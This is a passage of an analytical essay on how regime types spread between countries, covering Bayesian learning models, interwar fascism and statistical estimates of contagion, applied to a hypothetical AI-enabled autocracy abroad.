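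Abramson and Montero used data for 1951 to 2000 and based the initial beliefs on growth between 1875 and 1950, when autocracies grew by an average of 1.8% a year and democracies by 2.2%. One of the many versions of the model they report, which uses an alternative measure of democracy, correctly predicted 95% of regime choices and dated 46% of the transitions to within two years. With beliefs held fixed, it predicted 88% of the choices and none of the transitions. Adding a separate measure of how democratic each country's neighbours were barely improved the predictions, which suggests that elites were reacting more to how well other regimes performed than to how common they were.

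The model's fit is limited evidence. The model has several adjustable numbers for every country, which makes it easier to match the past, although it also did well on years outside the period used to estimate it. The researchers also inferred elites' beliefs from what countries did, without asking the elites themselves, so the results show only that regimes changed roughly as they would have if elites had made these calculations.

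The estimates of *b* matter a great deal for an AI autocracy. When Abramson and Montero let the effect of growth vary by region, an extra percentage point of growth raised the odds of keeping power by 5 to 6% under democracy. Under autocracy, it lowered those odds by about 4% in Asia and Oceania and 2% elsewhere. In simpler regressions in the same appendix, growth also helps autocrats, but only about half as much as it helps elected governments. The direction of the effect under autocracy is therefore unsettled, but both methods suggest that growth does less to keep autocrats in power than elected governments.

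Rulers like those in the model would therefore have little reason to become autocrats, or to stay autocrats, just because an autocracy elsewhere was booming. They would be more likely to abandon democracy because democracies were doing badly, which fits Michael Miller's finding that democracy spreads when the world's democracies prosper. An AI autocracy would attract other rulers mainly because its leader had become very hard to remove. The model does not cover that kind of learning, because its elites revise only their beliefs about growth.

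Abramson and Montero predict that another Great Depression would return some democracies to authoritarian rule. Buera and colleagues similarly predict, in the 2010 version of their model, that 5 to 10% of market-oriented countries would go back to state intervention. In their 2008 version, the same slump in 1961, when most countries relied on state intervention, would have spread market policies instead. A worldwide slump discredits whatever most countries are doing, because most of the bad news comes from them. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, democracies recovered much better than autocracies, and Abramson and Montero think this led many elites to change their minds about democracy. An AI autocracy that kept growing while the democracies were in recession would benefit from the same kind of contrast.

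### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The elite of a middle-income democracy expects democracy to deliver growth of 2% a year. Its estimate for autocracy is 1.5%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. An AI autocracy abroad then grows by an average of 6% a year for ten years. Growth in any country varies from year to year with a standard deviation of four points, so some of the 6% could be luck.

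Bayes' rule gives the new evidence a share *w* of the final estimate and leaves the rest to the prior. After *n* years,

w = n / (n + 4²/1²) = n / (n + 16)

After ten years, *w* is 10/26, or about 0.38, so the elite's estimate of autocracy's effect on growth in the exemplar rises from 1.5% to 1.5 + 0.38 × (6 − 1.5), or about 3.2%.

The elite still has to decide how much this applies to its own country. In Abramson and Montero's model, beliefs about two countries are more closely correlated the nearer the countries are. If the correlation is *r*, the elite's estimate for its home country moves *r* times as much as its estimate for the exemplar. The table uses assumed correlations of 0.5, which allows for distance alone, and 0.2, which also allows for a different economy and society.

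| How far the exemplar's record applies at home | Expected growth under autocracy at home | Chance that autocracy would beat democracy's 2% | Year in which the elite first expects autocracy to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully (r = 1) | 3.2% | 94% | 3rd |
| Discounted for distance (r = 0.5) | 2.4% | 65% | 5th |
| Discounted for distance and dissimilarity (r = 0.2) | 1.8% | 44% | 21st |

The same ten years would persuade a close neighbour but not a distant, very different country. The chance that autocracy would do better starts at 31%, so even the most sceptical elite becomes somewhat more favourable. If a recession had meanwhile lowered that elite's estimate for democracy from 2% to 1.7%, it would now expect autocracy to do better.

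Exaggerated statistics matter less than distance. If the elite applied Martinez's correction and assumed true growth of 4.4%, its estimate with a correlation of 0.5 would be 2.1%, barely above its estimate for democracy. It would take until the ninth year, instead of the fifth, to rate autocracy higher.

The result depends most on how certain the elite was initially. By 2001, after fifty years of watching other countries, the median country in Buera and colleagues' 2008 version had an uncertainty of only 0.4 points about the effects of markets and state intervention. With a prior that firm about autocracy, the elite would raise its estimate only to 1.9% after ten years, even if it thought the exemplar's experience applied fully at home. Elites have already seen many autocracies, so one more success should change few minds. But if they regarded AI-enabled autocracy as a new kind of regime,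 they would give little weight to the records of earlier autocracies and start out much less certain. A few good years could then persuade them, which would give rulers who wanted to copy it a strong reason to call it new.

### Learning from a vivid case

Weyland thinks people rarely learn this way. In his account, they rely on inferential shortcuts, rules of thumb that psychologists have studied since the 1970s. One is to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, so that a single dramatic success outweighs many dull or failed cases. Another is to assume that what worked in another country will work in their own because the two look alike, without checking whether they are similar in the ways that matter.

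In support, Weyland (2009) argues in *Diffusion Dynamics in European and Latin American Democratization* that challenges to autocrats now spread between countries much more slowly than they did in the nineteenth century, but succeed more often. In 1848, news of a revolution in Paris brought crowds onto the streets in Vienna and Berlin within weeks, but most of that year's risings failed. There were no mass parties yet, so ordinary people with little information had to decide for themselves whether to join, and they rashly followed the foreign example. In the twentieth century, they followed parties and other organisations, whose leaders knew more and waited for a good moment. One of Weyland's cases is Chile's return to democracy in the 1980s.

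Careful learners probably wouldn't have moved fastest when they had the least information. But the change over time also limits what the shortcuts can explain, because Weyland himself argues that experienced leaders are less prone to rash copying. Most of the people who would copy an AI autocracy are experienced leaders with ministries and intelligence services to advise them. The obvious exceptions are a newly elected outsider without a real party and a dictator whose advisers are afraid to disagree. Weyland has also applied the argument to interwar dictatorships, where some of the would-be imitators were party leaders.

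Commentators can also be overly impressed by a single case. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* quotes the columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote in 2009 that one-party rule by a "reasonably enlightened" group, as in China, can have "great advantages". The paper itself finds that democracy increases growth. Both claims can be true, since a few autocracies can do very well while most do badly, but people remember China's success much more easily than an average across countries.

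Experiments in Argentina show more directly how people learn about other regimes. Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Grass Seems Greener*, surveyed 11,377 people during the 2023 presidential election. Before they received any information, 47% thought that right-wing populist governments produced better economic results than non-populist ones. Few thought the same of left-wing populists, who had recently governed Argentina with poor results. The researchers conclude that people are more likely to be too optimistic about regimes they have not lived under. Nobody has yet lived under a full AI-enabled autocracy, so people would have little experience to check their opinions of one against.

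In the first experiment, some respondents read that, according to academic research, such governments usually do worse. Their expectations of right-wing populist governments fell by 0.16 standard deviations and their support by 0.15. Information about military regimes had similar effects. The second experiment was about a famous case in a neighbouring country, Pinochet's Chile. Respondents read that its economy had done well or badly, in a message from an academic article, a newspaper or social media. On average, a message moved expectations of authoritarian rule by 0.06 standard deviations and support for it by 0.03.

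A vivid neighbouring case therefore moved people no more than a dry summary of research and, if anything, less. This does not fit the idea that single examples dominate, but it is a weak test, because Argentines already had opinions about Pinochet and learned nothing dramatic from a short text. Other results do not fully fit either account. Bad news about Chile changed beliefs more than good news did, and social media had much less effect than newspapers or academic sources. People who read something that contradicted their views became less willing to receive more information, whereas a calculating learner would have no reason to stop reading. The participants were also voters answering a survey, with far less at stake than a ruler deciding how to stay in power.

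### How elites would react to one striking success

Suppose an AI autocracy puts down a large uprising within a day, without bloodshed, and its economy then booms for three years. In the worked example, three years are just enough to persuade foreign elites who think its experience applies fully to their own country, but not those who discount it. Most careful learners would wait, and the first to move would be in nearby countries at a similar level of development. If Weyland is right that leaders rely on mental shortcuts, the suppression of the uprising would influence them more than the growth figures, and some would react within months, even in countries where the system had little chance of working.

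Existing evidence doesn't settle which reaction is more likely. The finding that countries learn most from their neighbours fits the calculating account, since nearby countries are often similar, but it also fits the shortcut account, since people hear more about nearby countries. The effect of a shared language is harder to explain as calculation, because it is not obvious that a policy would work better in a country that shares a language with the one that tried it first. The shared language may just make the example easier to notice.

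The failures of other AI autocracies would better test whether foreign elites learn carefully or rely on shortcuts. If five governments had tried the system and four had collapsed, a careful learner would consider all five and probably conclude that the survivor had been lucky or had unusual advantages, while someone relying on shortcuts would remember the survivor. Rash imitators would also fail more often, as the revolutionaries of 1848 did, because they would copy the system before they had the money, engineers and loyal police it needed.

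The two accounts also differ on what would happen if the exemplar later ran into trouble. One bad year after ten good ones would barely change a Bayesian's estimate. But if one vivid success had won the imitators over, an equally vivid disaster, such as the ruler's own AI systems turning on him, could put many of them off just as quickly.

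## Communism and fascism between the wars: imitation and backlash

Lenin's Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in 1917 and then won a civil war, Benito Mussolini became prime minister of Italy in 1922, and Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany in 1933. Between the world wars, democracy also gave way to dictatorship across most of central, eastern and southern Europe. People who believe that successful dictatorships are contagious cite this period more than any other. But most of the new dictatorships looked little like Lenin's, Mussolini's or Hitler's, and political scientists disagree about how much their founders were copying anyone.

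Some democracies fell because Germany invaded them, not because they imitated it. By 1942, the low point of Huntington's first reverse wave, Germany had conquered Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands and France.

### Hegemonic shocks

Gunitsky (2014) argues in *From Shocks to Waves* that great powers drive regime waves. When a great power suddenly rises or falls, which Gunitsky calls a hegemonic shock, other countries move towards the regime of a rising power and away from that of a falling one. Gunitsky identifies the twentieth century's shocks as the two world wars, the Great Depression and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

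A rising power can impose its regime by coercion, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945, or offer incentives to adopt it, as the United States did with Marshall Plan aid. Other countries may also copy it on their own. After the First World War the United States did little to promote democracy in Europe, but its victory made democracy look like the stronger system, and many new states adopted it.

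Gunitsky thinks emulation follows a shock because the shock reveals how effective different regimes are. In ordinary years, foreigners have to rely largely on official statistics and staged displays. A world war or a depression strains every regime at once, and no government can easily hide a defeat or mass unemployment. A regional war can have the same effect. *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring* (Gunitsky 2014) describes how Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905 encouraged constitutional reformers in Iran, partly because Asia's only constitutional state had beaten the major Western power that lacked a constitution. The war also tied up Russian troops who might have crushed the reformers, so admiration for Japan was only part of the reason they acted.

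The same paper separates waves that start with a shift among the great powers from those that pass between neighbours. It borrows an image from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people on a street all put up umbrellas when it begins to rain. Most are reacting to the rain, though a few may open theirs because they see others doing so. The rain can stand for the rise of a great power, in which case one country is still influencing the rest, or for a common shock such as a worldwide slump. The Depression was both a worldwide slump and a shift among the great powers, which makes the 1930s hard to interpret.

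In Gunitsky's account of the 1930s, the Depression discredited American democracy while Germany recovered quickly under Hitler, and fascism began to look like an attractive alternative to stagnant democracies. Germany also supported fascist sympathisers abroad and expanded its trade, and turned to conquest only at the end of the decade.

Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*, debated this account with Gunitsky, who had expanded it into a book, *Aftershocks* (2017). One reviewer, Kyle Lascurettes, at first doubted that the Depression belonged on the list, since Germany never overtook the United States in power. The book's evidence of Nazi prestige partly persuaded Lascurettes, but it also raised the possibility that foreigners sometimes badly misjudge which regimes are succeeding. If so, an AI autocracy could attract imitators just by seeming to pull ahead.

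Both reviewers also asked whether regime change might cause the shock instead of following it. By the power index Gunitsky uses, the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in the mid-1980s and declined most steeply between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments in Eastern Europe had fallen. Gunitsky accepted that Soviet reforms may have caused that shock, but replied that it affected other countries in much the same way as earlier shocks had.

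Gunitsky also discussed China in the reply. Its rise has so far been gradual, but Gunitsky would expect more countries to abandon democratic institutions if that rise became sudden, perhaps because another economic crisis discredited democracy. By the same reasoning, an AI autocracy that pulled ahead over thirty years would have fewer imitators than one that did so in three.

### The statistical tests

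Gunitsky tested the theory on data for 1900 to 2000. In simplified form, the test is

democracy score = a + b × (recent change in a great power's share of power) + other factors

The score comes from Polity IV, a dataset that rates regimes from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). The share is the great power's portion of the leading states' combined power, measured by an index of population, industry and military strength. The other factors include income, growth, a country's past regimes and how democratic its neighbours are. If the theory is right, *b* should be positive for the United States and negative for Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

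*Robustness Checks*, the supplement to the 2014 article, reports two versions of the test that compare each country with itself over time. The table gives the estimates of *b*, with standard errors in brackets.

| Great power | Change in power averaged over five years | Change over one year, allowing for last year's democracy score | Observations (country-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.7 (1.8) | 1.1 (0.3) | about 7,000 |
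| Nazi Germany | −31.1 (12.5) | −6.0 (4.2) | about 520 |
| Soviet Union | −23.7 (4.4) | −4.5 (1.1) | about 5,800 |

All six estimates have the expected sign, and those for the United States and the Soviet Union are statistically significant. The German result is much weaker and is significant only in the five-year version. Taken at face value, that estimate means that if Germany's share of power rose by one percentage point a year for five years, other countries' scores would be about 0.3 points lower on a scale that spans 20 points. Given the margin of error, the drop could be anywhere from less than 0.1 to almost 0.6 points.

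Even that margin is probably too narrow. Germany's share of power in a given year is the same for every country in the data, so the 520 observations come from a single rise that lasted at most a dozen years. Anything else that damaged democracy in many countries during those years could produce the same result. The test controls for each country's own growth, which removes part of the Depression's effect, but not the loss of faith in democracy that the slump caused even in countries it hit less hard. The test also cannot separate emulation from coercion and inducement, because all three would make *b* negative.

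### Why waves roll back

Most democratic waves partly or wholly reverse. Gunitsky compares them to stock market bubbles because a burst of enthusiasm carries democracy into countries that cannot sustain it. The companion paper gives four reasons for the reversals.

The coalitions that overthrow autocrats tend to break up once they have won. After the First World War, workers and the middle classes built democracies together in much of Europe, but once the danger of collapse had passed, the middle classes tried to exclude the workers. Surviving autocrats also adapt. After Zambia's president, Kenneth Kaunda, lost an election in 1991, other African leaders began to advise each other on how to hold elections without losing them. Reformers who rely on the mental shortcuts that Weyland describes attempt revolutions where they have little chance of success. The foreign pressure that follows a shock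 also fades, and domestic conditions matter more again.

Gunitsky applied this theory only to democracy. Lascurettes objected that everything in it except the collapse of coalitions should apply to other regimes too. Gunitsky found the idea intriguing but said the twentieth century offers no good test, because foreign armies destroyed the fascist regimes and Soviet force kept the communist ones in power. He added that when one attempt at autocracy fails, another autocracy often replaces it. If so, a country that copied an AI autocracy badly might lose its ruler without becoming a democracy again.

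### Lenin's failed imitators

In *Assault on Democracy*, Weyland (2021) attributes the interwar collapse of democracy mainly to fear. The Russian Revolution persuaded radicals in many countries that they could repeat Lenin's unlikely success. Communists proclaimed soviet republics in Hungary and Bavaria in 1919 and rose up in Berlin, and strikes and rebellions broke out as far away as Brazil and Australia. Weyland said in a podcast interview that every one of these attempts eventually failed (Democracy Paradox, *Kurt Weyland Distinguishes Between Fascism and Authoritarianism*, 2021). Poorer countries lacked a labour movement strong enough to carry out a revolution, and richer ones had a large middle class that blocked it.

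The attempted revolutions frightened far more people than they inspired, and the people they frightened had more money and weapons. In Germany, even the Social Democrats joined forces with the old imperial army to put down the uprisings. The Italian state was weaker and did little when peasants seized land and workers occupied factories in the north. Landowners and businesses there paid fascist gangs to fight the left, and the movement that grew out of those gangs brought Mussolini to power.

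Fear of the communist example thus helped to create the fascist one, and in this period the failed autocratic wave on the left was a major cause of the successful one on the right. Autocratic waves of the left and the right may still have their own trajectories, as the political scientist Dan Slater argues in Democracy Paradox's *Dan Slater Says Authoritarian Ideologies Still Matter* (2026).

### Dictatorship as a defence against fascism

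Fascism then frightened conservatives. Weyland distinguishes it sharply from the conservative authoritarianism that became much more common. Fascist leaders mobilised the masses, used violence freely and wanted to transform society. Conservative authoritarians wanted to preserve or restore an old hierarchy and keep ordinary people out of politics. They shared the fascists' hatred of communism, but they had seen Hitler take office with the help of German conservatives who expected to control him, then push them aside within months. In 1934 he had General Kurt von Schleicher, his predecessor as chancellor, murdered.

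Conservatives dealt with fascist movements in two ways. In Brazil, Portugal and Spain, they used the movements and then subdued them. Getúlio Vargas, the president of Brazil, let the country's large fascist movement believe it would have an important role if it helped him become a dictator. After he became one, he dropped the movement and crushed the small rebellion that followed. In Austria, Estonia and Romania, leaders who had risen democratically shut down democracy to keep fascists from winning power.

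Weyland calls the combined fear of communism and fascism a double deterrent effect. It explains why democracy collapsed in so many countries even though hardly any fully copied Russia or Italy.

Real fear is hard to tell apart from a convenient excuse. Weyland acknowledges that some leaders used the fascist threat partly as a pretext, and Gunitsky, in an endorsement printed with *Assault on Democracy*, calls the anxieties of the time "often irrational and self-serving". Estonia is good evidence that some of the fear was real. Konstantin Päts, a conservative leader, seized power there in 1934 after a radical right-wing league had done surprisingly well in elections. The Estonian Social Democrats supported the coup even though they lost democratic rights as a result, which makes little sense unless they thought the alternative was worse. The evidence from Austria is less clear. The chancellor,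 Engelbert Dollfuss, closed parliament in 1933 and banned a Nazi movement that really was dangerous, but he also destroyed the Social Democratic Party, which opposed the Nazis.

Fascism was hardly contagious if we count only the countries that became fascist, but it may have been quite contagious if we count all those that became autocracies. Governments that feared an AI autocracy could likewise become more autocratic. They might suspend elections to guard against its agents, or against a coup at home by people with similar tools. In the 1930s, conservative dictators could block fascism without building mass movements of their own, but a government afraid of AI-enabled enemies would probably want AI surveillance and AI weapons for itself. Backlash could then produce more AI-enabled autocracies, even if their rulers detested the original.

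### The German exception

Germany was the only country to copy fascism in full. *International Influences and Democratic Regression in Interwar Europe* (Møller, Skaaning and Tolstrup, 2016) documents Mussolini's influence on the Nazis. A week after Mussolini's followers marched on Rome in October 1922, Hermann Esser, who had helped found the Nazi Party, announced that Hitler was Germany's Mussolini. Hitler cited Mussolini as an inspiration shortly before his failed putsch in Munich in 1923, and again at his trial.

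This meets most of the tests for emulation. Hitler knew about the exemplar, acted later and said he was following it. But copying didn't bring him to power. The putsch, the most direct imitation, collapsed at once, and he became chancellor only ten years later, after the Depression and a series of elections had made his party the largest in Germany.

Weyland explains the exception by arguing that German society was too modern for conservative authoritarianism and not democratic enough to resist fascism. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from 1930 to 1932, already governed largely by presidential decree. His successor, Franz von Papen, wanted an authoritarian system similar to Portugal's. But millions of Germans belonged to parties, unions and paramilitary groups, and a small elite could not simply tell them to stay out of politics. Only a mass movement such as the Nazis' could replace the republic.

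Nazi Germany also went well beyond the Italian regime it copied. Mussolini needed years to dismantle Italian democracy, and he always had to share power with the king and accommodate the Church. Hitler destroyed German democracy within about six months and went on to plan a war of conquest and genocide that had no Italian model. A country that copies an autocracy can therefore be far more dangerous than the one it copies, especially if it is also much stronger.

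### Foreign example and foreign pressure

Møller, Skaaning and Tolstrup examined whether foreign examples or foreign pressure did more harm to democracy between 1919 and 1938. They looked for signs of each in Poland, Austria and Denmark, such as politicians who cited Mussolini or foreign governments that funded extremists, and then surveyed the rest of Europe more briefly. They concluded that examples mattered much more, with Austria a partial exception.

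Poland is their clearest case of a leader who copied a tactic. Marshal Józef Piłsudski had no interest in fascist ideology, but he had noticed that Mussolini had taken Rome despite facing a much stronger army. He marched on Warsaw in May 1926, expecting to win by moral authority and without bloodshed. No foreign power had prompted him. Unlike Mussolini's government, the one he set up still held elections and wanted the public to be passive. It became more repressive in the 1930s, as dictatorship became fashionable elsewhere, and in 1937 his political heirs founded a movement modelled on the fascist parties.

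Others borrowed just as selectively. General Miguel Primo de Rivera, who took power in Spain in 1923, called Mussolini his inspiration and teacher, but waited until 1929 to propose reorganising his party along fascist lines, and lost power before he could do it. Mussolini's example also encouraged coups in Bulgaria, Albania, Greece and Yugoslavia during the 1920s, though fascist ideas had only a minor role in them. Rulers could take the strong leader and the ban on the left without the mass movement that might have threatened them. *Working across bounded entities*, a study of how fascist ideas travelled, calls this "fascism-minus-revolution" and argues that it could appeal to many more people abroad than fascism itself.

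In Austria, the influence of Italy's example is hard to separate from foreign pressure. Dollfuss modelled his regime on Italian fascism and wrote to Mussolini for advice. But he accepted help from Mussolini too, who had been arming Austria's right-wing paramilitaries since 1928 and urged him to crush the Social Democrats. Dollfuss was also defending himself against Germany, which backed a terrorist campaign by the Austrian Nazis. They assassinated him in July 1934.

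Møller, Skaaning and Tolstrup criticise Gunitsky for not ranking the three mechanisms and for neglecting conditions inside the countries affected. They agree with Weyland's earlier work that great powers seldom change other regimes by direct action, but they think shifts in power determine how strongly a country's example influences others. Mussolini's takeover had modest effects abroad, whereas Hitler's, in a much more powerful country, was followed by a rush of coups and crackdowns. Their explanation is plausible, though by 1933 the Depression had also been under way for more than three years.

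They count an example as influential whether it inspired people or alarmed them, so their conclusion doesn't show that admiration mattered more than fear. They also left the six countries with the most fragile democracies out of their detailed cases because they considered democracy there doomed from the start. If they are right about those six, which included Romania and Yugoslavia, foreign examples may have affected the date and style of the new dictatorships there more than whether they arose.

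Fascism gained little ground in the strongest democracies. In Denmark the four main parties agreed on a large package of economic and social reforms on 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor. Parliament later banned political uniforms, and the Conservative leader purged his party's youth wing of Nazi imitators. In the Netherlands the Nazi takeover in neighbouring Germany made the main parties more committed to democracy and reduced support for the small fascist party. Weyland reports that Cornell, Møller and Skaaning found, in *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years* (2017) and a later book, that Western democracies established before the First World War survived the period's crises and only new and fragile ones broke down.

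However, a country could stay democratic without a long democratic history. Weyland (2021), in *The Edges of the Autocratic Wave*, lists Finland and Czechoslovakia alongside France as countries that kept democracy despite serious attacks from the fascist right, and Czechoslovakia had existed only since 1918. Fear of a foreign model can therefore strengthen a democracy as well as end it. In Denmark and the Netherlands, the main parties trusted each other enough to work together, while in Austria the left and the right each had a private army.

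### The Depression as a common shock

The Depression would have endangered democracies even if Hitler had never taken power. The 2016 study cites *Economic crisis and democratic breakdown in the interwar years* (Møller, Schmotz and Skaaning, 2015) for the conclusion that the crisis generally helped to trigger democratic breakdowns. Wasser (2018), in a doctoral dissertation, argues that the Depression also explains why so many governments adopted policies of the radical right. The authoritarian states founded in the 1920s mostly had traditional aims. After 1929, capitalist states found it very hard to combine full employment, free labour and profitable business, and had to start managing their economies. Several might have adopted similar policies without Germany's example.

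But the Depression cannot explain the dictatorships in Italy, Spain, Poland and Yugoslavia, where democracy had fallen before the Wall Street crash of October 1929. An earlier common shock, the First World War, could account for some of these cases, since it left behind new states with disputed borders, ethnic conflict and, in several countries, hyperinflation. Neither shock explains the details that leaders took from abroad, such as Piłsudski's march or the Polish movement of 1937. The most reasonable reading is that war and depression made many democracies vulnerable, and that foreign examples affected who attacked them, when and in what style. It is impossible to say how many would have survived without those examples.

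Cheap AI would also be a common shock, but it would mainly strengthen whoever was already in charge, whereas the Depression weakened governments of every sort and gave their opponents an opening. The danger would therefore come more from sitting leaders like Päts and Dollfuss than from movements like the Nazis.

### Slow waves that succeed

Sitting leaders and generals copy foreign examples differently from crowds. Weyland (2016), in *Patterns of Diffusion*, argues that autocratic waves move more slowly than many democratic ones but succeed more often. Established organisations such as armies usually lead the overthrow of democracy, whereas the loosely organised crowds of the Arab Spring in 2011, like those of 1848, moved fast and mostly failed. Weyland finds the slower, more successful pattern in interwar Europe and in the military dictatorships that spread through Latin America in the 1960s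 and 1970s.

An army can wait for a good moment to act. Its officers know more than a crowd about who would resist, can plan in secret, and have a great deal to lose from a failed coup. A crowd has to act while people are excited, because it may never gather again. An army also has the weapons and the chain of command to complete a coup once it begins.

The interwar dates fit this well. After Mussolini took office in 1922, coups or royal dictatorships followed in Spain and Bulgaria in 1923, Poland in 1926, Yugoslavia in 1929, Estonia and Latvia in 1934, Greece in 1936 and Romania in 1938. Generals, kings or serving politicians led all of them. Insurgent movements made many of the failed attempts, including Hitler's putsch in 1923, the Austrian Nazis' putsch in 1934 and a rising by the Estonian league in 1935.

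Lenin's imitators also wanted dictatorships, but they moved as fast as the crowds of 1848 and failed just as badly. A wave's success therefore depends more on who leads it than on whether it aims at democracy or autocracy. The comparison also slightly overstates the success of autocratic waves, because a coup counts as successful once it has ended democracy, while a democratic revolution has to build something that lasts.

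Most potential imitators of an AI autocracy already control an army and a police force. If they behaved like the generals and prime ministers of the interwar years, the first might not act for several years, and most might not act for more than a decade. It would therefore be little reassurance if no country had copied an AI autocracy five years after its first great success.

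## Statistical estimates of how far regime change spreads

Case studies such as those of Piłsudski and Dollfuss can show that one ruler followed another's example, but not how often rulers do so. To estimate that, political scientists have run regressions on up to two centuries of regime changes. Most find that regime change spreads between countries, though often weakly. But they mostly study the spread of democracy, and part of the effect they measure may not be imitation.

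### How researchers estimate contagion

The basic method is to compare what happens in a country with what happens in other countries connected to it. In simplified form,

change in democracy score = a + ρ × (average change among neighbours) + other factors

The coefficient ρ (rho) is the share of the change in a country's neighbours that the country takes on. If ρ is 0.1 and all of a country's neighbours lose ten points, the country loses one point more than it otherwise would have.

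Researchers vary almost every part of this equation. Some use the neighbours' level of democracy instead of the change in it, or record only whether a country crossed the line between autocracy and democracy. "Neighbours" can mean countries that share a border, allies, trading partners or regimes of the same type. Zhukov and Stewart warn in *Choosing Your Neighbors* that the definition of neighbours can strongly affect the size of the estimate, and that researchers in international relations usually choose it ad hoc.

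### Why clusters prove little

If two neighbouring countries each lose four points within a few years, the second may have copied the first. But a common shock would also make ρ positive, for instance if both governments relied on copper exports and the price fell. So would shared traits, such as strong armies and weak courts, which would put both countries at risk of a coup in any decade. And if each country's decline worsened the other's, a simple regression would count the same influence twice.

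The standard remedies are only partial. Researchers can give each country its own constant in the equation, called a country fixed effect, which removes the influence of anything permanent, such as colonial history. Year fixed effects do the same for anything that affects the whole world at once. Neither removes the influence of regional shocks, such as a drought in West Africa or a debt crisis in Latin America. Researchers can also use only neighbours' earlier regime changes, since a later event cannot cause an earlier one. But if an economic crisis reaches one country a year before the next, any regime changes it causes will still look like copying.

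*Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization* (Gleditsch and Ward 2006) calls this an inverse form of Galton's problem, because the danger here is mistaking independent cases for copies.

### Estimates for neighbouring countries

*Diffusion Is No Illusion* (Brinks and Coppedge, 2006) tracks the world's countries from 1972 to 1996 on a 13-point scale based on ratings by Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political rights and civil liberties. The researchers assumed that the more a country differs from its neighbours, the more pressure it faces to change. Scores stayed the same in almost three-quarters of cases, so they first estimated how likely a country's score was to change in a given year, and then the size and direction of any change.

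When the average gap between a country and its neighbours was one point, the country moved towards them by about 0.23 points in each year that its score changed. That estimate uses country fixed effects. With region fixed effects instead, it falls to 0.065. If the gap stayed the same, a country would need about four such years to move by one point at the higher rate and about fifteen at the lower.

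Brinks and Coppedge report two other results that bear on what an AI autocracy might do. Giving more weight to rich or large neighbours did not clearly improve their estimates, so a powerful neighbour seemed to matter no more than a weak one. Turmoil in a neighbouring country made a country less likely to change regime in the following year, and they suggest that governments may respond to trouble abroad by clamping down at home.

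Gleditsch and Ward studied complete changes of regime. They classed a country as a democracy if it scored at least 7 on Polity's scale of institutionalised democracy, and counted all states within 500 kilometres as its neighbours. A typical autocracy with few democratic neighbours had a less than 1.5% chance of democratising in a given year. The chance passed 10% when more than three-quarters of the neighbours were democracies, and was higher still if a neighbour had just become a democracy. These results held for 1951 to 1998 and for 1875 to 1998, with controls for income (or energy use, in the longer period), civil war and the share of democracies in the world.

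The smallest estimates come from *The Democratic Domino Theory* (2009). Leeson and Dean used Polity scores, which rate how democratic a country is, to measure changes over four-year periods in more than 130 countries between 1850 and 2000. Their headline estimate is that countries "catch" about 11% of the average change among the countries they border. With country and year fixed effects, most of their main estimates are between 1 and 5%. When they exclude islands and look only at 1951 to 2001, the estimate is about 33%, but it falls to between 12 and 18% with fixed effects.

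Leeson and Dean argue that reverse causation is not a concern because no country can choose its neighbours, but neighbours can still suffer the same shock, such as a drought. In one of their two models, the coefficient measures how similar neighbours are in the changes the model does not explain, and a regional shock would produce that similarity. The two models often give almost the same answer, so we cannot tell from these results how much of the 11% is contagion.

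### Two borders away

Leeson and Dean illustrate the 11% with an imaginary collapse of democracy in the United States. If the US score fell from 10 to 3, Canada, which has no other neighbour, would lose 0.77 points. Mexico would lose only 0.26, because it also borders Guatemala and Belize and the United States makes up a third of its neighbourhood.

The same arithmetic works for a larger fall and a longer chain. Suppose country A drops from 9 to −7, a loss of 16 points that turns a secure democracy into a harsh autocracy. Country B borders A, and country C borders B but not A. If every country has *n* neighbours, and we ignore the tiny effects that travel back from C to B,

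fall in B = 16 × ρ/n

fall in C = 16 × (ρ/n)²

| Spread rate (ρ) | Neighbours per country | Fall in B | Fall in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, the top of the usual range with fixed effects | 4 | 0.20 points | 0.003 points |
| 0.11, the headline estimate | 4 | 0.44 points | 0.01 points |
| 0.11 | 2 | 0.88 points | 0.05 points |
| 0.17, the largest of the main estimates | 2 | 1.36 points | 0.12 points |

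Even in the last row, the effect on C would be very small. But these are averages, which can hide rare disasters. An average fall of 0.44 points could mean that every country in B's position becomes slightly less free, or that 35 out of 36 don't change at all and one falls as far as A did.

On that second reading, A's collapse would add about 3 percentage points to the chance of collapse in each of its four neighbours, or 0.11 further collapses on average. Including the collapses those would cause in turn, the total is about 0.12. A chain of collapses sustains itself only if each one causes at least one more on average, and this estimate is far below that. Countries' influence on each other would also do little to amplify a common shock. If cheap AI directly took five points off every country's score, that influence would add only about 0.6 points to the drop.

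The figures might be too low for an AI autocracy, for three reasons. Leeson and Dean compare changes within the same four years, so they would miss imitators who took a decade, as many did between the wars. Each of their samples includes only countries that existed throughout its period, so Germany, Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia appear only in samples that start in 1951 or later, and the estimates leave out much of the best-known wave of new dictatorships. Their coefficient also averages over all kinds of political change, most of which no foreign leader would have seen as a model.

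### Similar regimes and allies

Rulers may pay more attention to countries like their own than to countries nearby. According to Goldring and Greitens in *The importance of regime similarity to explain democratic diffusion*, Chinese-language sources show that in 1989 the Chinese Communist Party worried much more about Poland and Hungary than about the Philippines, South Korea and Taiwan. Popular movements had brought democracy to all three of these Asian neighbours. That February, before the Tiananmen Square protests, Premier Li Peng told President George H. W. Bush that China wanted to avoid Poland's labour problems.

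Goldring and Greitens then tested the idea on 199 autocratic regimes between 1961 and 2010. They compared the effects of events in neighbouring countries and in regimes of the same type, such as military, single-party or personal dictatorships. An autocracy was notably more likely to break down if several similar regimes had done so the year before, and the same was true of democratization. Similar regimes had a much larger effect than neighbours, and accounting for it removed much of the apparent effect of geography.

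If that is right, Leeson and Dean may have found so little contagion partly because they looked for it between neighbors rather than between similar regimes. A successful AI autocracy run by a single party might have more influence on a distant one-party state than on a neighboring democracy. But similar regimes also tend to suffer the same shocks. The communist governments of Eastern Europe had all relied on the threat of Soviet intervention, which Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew. Their fall within a few months of each other would look like diffusion among similar regimes even if none had influenced the others.

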